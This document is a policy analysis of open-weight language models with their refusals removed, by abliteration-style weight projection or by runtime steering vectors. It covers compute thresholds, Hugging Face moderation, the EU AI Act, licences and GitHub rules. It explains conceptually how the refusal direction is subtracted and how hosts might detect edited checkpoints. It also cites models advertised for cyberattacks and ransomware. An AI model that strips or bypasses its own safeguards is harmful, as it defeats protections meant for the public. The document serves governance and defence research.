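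Approval before release would suit open-weight models particularly well, because a regulator can withdraw a hosted service later but not a set of weights. The new regulator's rules would probably determine whether it examined the model with refusals removed. If it tested a model only as the developer delivered it, it could approve one that refused every dangerous request but became dangerous as soon as a user switched off the refusals with a toggle.

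Another difficulty is that the main duties in the existing California and New York laws begin at $500 million in revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and notes that it had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would reach about $210 million in 2026, still well below the threshold.

GLM-5.3 probably falls short of California's computing threshold too. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as 6 × the number of weights used for each token × the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, so reaching 10²⁶ would take:

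10²⁶ / (6 × 40,000,000,000) = about 417 trillion tokens

Alibaba reported about 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3. Later training also counts towards the total, but it would have to be extraordinarily large to make up the difference. A rule requiring testing without refusals would therefore still have missed GLM-5.3 if it had used the same thresholds. Legislators could cover such models by basing the threshold on what a model can do in tests, but someone would then have to test models from developers too small to fall under the present rules.

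## Rules for hosts, editors of weights and authors of engines

After a developer publishes a model, hosts, editors of weights and authors of engines all affect how easily people can use it without its refusals. A rule for one group may have no effect on the others, because an edited checkpoint runs in any engine that supports the original, and a runtime toggle works without an edited checkpoint.

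### The removal of one edited GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another edited GLM-5.3, which the account said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts openly promoted models for cyberattacks, and the makers of one model claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not the rest.

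The company's content policy partly explains this. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the relevant clause in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The clause bans content "designed to" disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to systems, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for either purpose.

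The ban on generating malicious code looks broader, but a checkpoint generates no code until somebody runs it. If the clause covered every model that can write malware on request, it would also cover the original GLM-5.3. The workable test is therefore the model's purpose, and the model removed in October failed it because its name mentioned attacks. The edited GLM-5.3 that stayed up may behave in much the same way, but its name doesn't mention them. This reading does not explain why Hugging Face kept models that other accounts promoted for attacks.

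Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, according to ConductAtlas. When users flag a model as high-risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face said it preferred users and publishers to settle conflicts themselves and would intervene "only when necessary".

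One clause is based on risk instead of purpose. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, people who upload a file must first take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This appears to cover vector files as well as edited checkpoints, and an editor who removes every refusal and adds no other protection would struggle to show that they complied. However, ConductAtlas indexes the clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere.

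### Filtering by tag, file or stated purpose

A host with millions of models needs some automatic way to decide which ones to examine. Each of the obvious filters has its own gaps:

| What the host checks | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it would catch wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and names | Models whose publishers say that they removed the refusals | Edited models with ordinary names; most toggles | Models for fiction or research that carry the same words |
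| Weights, compared with the original | Full projections, even without a label | Some models changed by further training; all toggles | Projections that change other behaviour, and edited models that have regained their refusals |
| Answers to harmful requests | Any checkpoint that complies, however it came to do so | All toggles, because the checkpoint refuses as normal | Base models that never had refusal training |
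| Stated purpose | Models and vector files advertised for attacks | The same files with a neutral description | Security tools described in frank language |

Tags are the easiest thing for a host to check, but if a host removed every model with a certain tag, publishers would leave the tag off. Researchers and users would then lose the tag they now use to tell what a checkpoint is. Restricting downloads of tagged models would give publishers less reason to hide the edit than deleting the models would.

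Comparing a model's weights with those of the original is harder to evade, and it would be useful now, while permanent edits to the weights are the most common way to remove safeguards. NPR cites research by NCITE, a US government-supported counterterrorism research consortium, that found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models stripped of their safeguards by other methods. But the host would need the right original for each comparison, and publishers often don't name it.

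A seller can change a model's stated purpose in a minute. Filtering models by stated purpose still has some effect, because a seller who can't advertise a model for attacks will find it harder to reach people who want one for that use.

### Why vector files are harder to classify

A host could compare a vector file with a model's known refusal direction. In the toy example, suppose a file contains (1.2, 1.6). Dividing by its length, 2, gives (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction. A list of banned checksums would be easy to evade, because doubling every number in the file changes the checksum but not the direction.

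The host can tell from the match which behaviour the file concerns, but not whether its users want more refusals or fewer. An engine can remove (0.6, 0.8) from the activations to suppress refusals. It can also add the same list to make the model refuse more, which is close to what Lee and colleagues did to build their conditional refusals. The file's contents are identical in both cases unless it also records a sign or some instructions.

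A host can tell that an edited checkpoint was changed to reduce refusals, because the refusal direction is missing from its matrices. To classify a vector file, however, the host has to read its description, the accompanying code and the discussion around it.

It is even harder to set rules for an engine, because it uses the same few lines of arithmetic to apply any direction. Programmers can also put a direction, which is a short list of numbers, directly into a program, where a host that scans for model files would miss it.

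### When an editor becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act doesn't address who is responsible after somebody modifies such a model, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission (2025) tried to fill this gap with guidelines that July. Under these, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

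Take a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took:

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, and training the model further would take about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A few projects do work on that scale. In the lineage study by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, one descendant of Llama 2 had been trained on more than a third as many tokens as its parent, so a similar project today would exceed the threshold.

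A projection edit comes nowhere near. The formula W' = W − r(rᵀW) needs about four operations for each weight, one multiplication and one addition to measure the refusal direction and the same again to subtract it. Even if the editor changed all 8 billion weights, the total would be:

4 × 8,000,000,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations

The threshold is 7.5 trillion times as high. The editor also has to run text through the model to find the direction, which takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A million tokens would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, one 15-millionth of the threshold.

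Many editors won't know how much computing went into the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that they can then use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The lower figure, about 3.3 × 10²², is a trillion times the computing needed for the projection.

It is less clear whether the amount of computing alone decides if a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the core test and the threshold as only indicative. On CMS's reading, a regulator could argue that an edit requiring almost no computing had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because many more people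 could now use its dangerous abilities. The FAQ's reading rules out that argument because such an edit falls below the threshold.

The FAQ is the better guide to how the Commission intends to apply its own rule, so an editor in the EU can probably publish a checkpoint with its safeguards removed without becoming a provider. An editor who did become a provider would have duties only for the modification, and might have to do little more than document it.

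### Whether a toggle is a modification

The guidelines measure the training compute used for a modification, and a runtime toggle involves no training. Its subtractions take perhaps a million operations per token in a model of this size. Even if a regulator counted those operations, an operator would have to generate about 240 quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The wording of the core test leaves more room for interpretation. CMS describes downstream modifiers as people who adapt a model already on the market, and a company that builds a permanent toggle into its service has arguably adapted one. A full toggle also gives the same answers as the matching weight edit, so if removing refusals changes systemic risk in one case, it does in the other. However, the company has not produced a new model that it could place on the market, because the developer's checkpoint is unchanged.

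The argument for calling it a modification seems stronger when a service's operator leaves the toggle on than when someone publishes only a vector file, because that publisher may never supply the model.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of whether its safeguards have been removed. It indicates how much the model could have learned, but removing refusals adds no knowledge. The Commission set the threshold high so that the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes would not count as providers. Lowering it enough to cover the removal of refusals by projection would also make everyone who trains a model on their company's emails a provider. A rule meant to cover the removal of safeguards would have to mention it explicitly.

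### What licences say

A developer can write such a rule into its licence. The use policy for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbids people to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures, or to help others do so. That wording covers both permanent edits and runtime toggles, and it could cover the publisher of a vector file.

Many other models come with no such term. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, lets anyone modify and redistribute the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence, used for gpt-oss and Qwen3, also requires people who pass on modified files to state prominently that they changed them. An editor who publishes a stripped gpt-oss without saying so therefore breaches the licence. This requirement doesn't apply to someone who uses a toggle, because they haven't modified any model files.

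A breach of licence is a matter between the developer and the person who broke the licence. If the developer complains, the breach gives a host a clear reason to remove the file, which is useful when the host's own policy is vague. But this depends on developers choosing to complain, and thousands of edited models remain online.

### Three possible rules for engines

A legislator or host that wanted to limit runtime toggles could target the steering feature, particular vector files, or harmful use.

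A ban on steering features would be the most direct way to restrict the run-time toggle, but it would also do the most harm to other uses. Researchers use the same feature to study how models work and to make them refuse more. The ban would be easy to evade, because the projection is one line of arithmetic and many engines are open source. It also wouldn't affect edited checkpoints.

A narrower rule, against specific vector files, wouldn't restrict the engine. It would mainly affect people who can't make such a file themselves, as happened when DwarfStar's author kept his private. To work, the rule would have to consider what the publisher says the file is for, since that can't be determined from its numbers alone.

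GitHub, which hosts much of the code for engines, already judges AI projects this way for a few uses. It prohibits projects that promote or support using AI tools to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation, links and user support. DwarfStar's steering feature would easily pass, but GitHub would prohibit the same code if it were packaged with a vector file and instructions for making extremist propaganda.

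GitHub is more permissive about hacking. It allows code that people can use for both attack and defence, including working exploits, because publishing it has educational value for security research. It restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that is using GitHub to deliver malware. Even then, it usually just requires people to log in, and lifts the restriction later where it can. By that standard, GitHub would keep hosting a general-purpose engine even if some of its users were criminals.

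Of the three kinds of rules, only those against harmful use apply equally to permanent edits, run-time toggles and ordinary jailbreaks. A person who runs a scam commits the same offence whichever method they used. But these rules apply after the harm, and enforcing them requires finding the person, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine.

Companies that run models for others are easier to find. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary based on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, calls for obligations that extend along the supply chain to these companies. Such a company chooses both the checkpoint and the engine's settings, so a duty to refuse certain requests would apply whether it had removed the refusals by editing the weights or at run time. The start-up selling access to an edited GLM-5.3 already has some of what it would need to comply. SC Media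 reported in September 2026 that it offered a moderation layer with which customers could set their own limits. A legal duty would take that choice away from customers. The commentary also warns that a company could host a model without its safeguards from a permissive jurisdiction, where such a duty wouldn't apply.

### Who needs a model without refusals

Security researchers have the clearest need for models without safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help to catch criminals and study cyberattacks. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Developers also need them for testing before release.

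In July 2026, commercial models declined to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in, and it turned to GLM-5.2. The attacker had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Boudier (2026) explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a post on Hugging Face's site, that forensic work meant giving a model large amounts of real attack data.

The episode is a stronger argument for open-weight models than for models with their safeguards removed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, as released, refused none of its exploit-building tasks, so a defender had little need to edit it for this kind of work. If the defenders had used a model that refused more, they might have needed to edit it or use a toggle that they could turn off afterwards.

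Most of these users could identify themselves. If a host asked people to do so before downloading an edited checkpoint, it would inconvenience a police laboratory much less than deleting the checkpoint would, and it would leave a record for investigators. There would be no such record of people who use toggles, which work on the original checkpoint, unless the host also asked everyone who downloads the original.

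### The dispute over distribution

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a site full of stripped models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering stripped models on a mass scale and without restriction.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool that automates the permanent edit, rejects the premise. He sees a language model as an information system much like a search engine, and says criminals use it because it is a tool. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He is working to keep his tool available in case hosts start taking down edited models.

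Tech Against Terrorism tested the comparison with a search engine. For its benchmark, it ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would find in a similar time, and compared that with the models' answers. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats that went beyond what the searches found. Only two of the 27 were stripped models, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their refusals. Hunter adds that some stripped models cheerfully encourage a user who describes a violent plan, which a page of search results doesn't do.

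Weidmann's point about power is harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders it had chosen. Whether or not that was right, a private company made the decision. But this is a better argument for broad access to capable models than for unconditional access. Letting any identifiable researcher download a model with its safeguards removed would address much of the concern.

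Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made the permanent edit possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". In their 2024 paper, he and his colleagues had judged that the method made it slightly easier to remove the safeguards from open-weight models but did not substantially change the risk of releasing them. That judgment was reasonable when the technique took expertise, but it is less obviously right now that people can use a ready-made tool or download a model that has already been edited.

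### Whether restricting edited models is pointless

People can get an edited model's behaviour from the original checkpoint by making changes at run time, and hosts will keep offering that checkpoint. This is one objection to any restriction on edited models, but it holds only if the people who lose access to an edited model would switch to run-time changes.

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people would download a particular edited model to do harm, and its host removes it. If 500 find a copy on another site, 100 set up a toggle, and 400 give up or settle for a model that refuses them, the removal has stopped 40% of them. It would be pointless only if almost nobody gave up or settled for a model that refuses.

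The number of new edited models jumped after a tool automated the edit, which suggests that convenience matters a great deal. A run-time toggle is still harder to set up than an edited checkpoint, and that difficulty should deter some people.

Re-uploading to another host is probably the bigger gap in enforcement. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. They had time to do this because Civitai had announced the ban in advance. Hosts can make such transfers harder by removing files without notice, which gives people less opportunity to copy them, and by coordinating with other hosts, which leaves fewer places to upload them.

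How much an attacker gains from removing safeguards also depends on the model. Fasano and colleagues usually got past the safeguards of the unedited GLM-5.3 with simple techniques, so an attacker who can't find an edited copy loses little. An edited copy helps more when the original model refuses well. In the terrorism benchmark, which used plain requests without jailbreaks, the 27 models together fully refused 57% of the time, while the two whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A host with limited staff would therefore do better to start with edited versions of capable models whose originals have strong refusals than with the models whose names sound most alarming.

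The objection will become stronger if vector files become as easy to find as edited checkpoints are now. A host that banned only edited checkpoints would speed this up by pushing publishers towards vector files, which are smaller and harder to classify. It could avoid this by applying the same conditions to anything published to suppress refusals, whether a checkpoint, an adapter or a vector file. The rule would still not cover private vector files or people who make their own.
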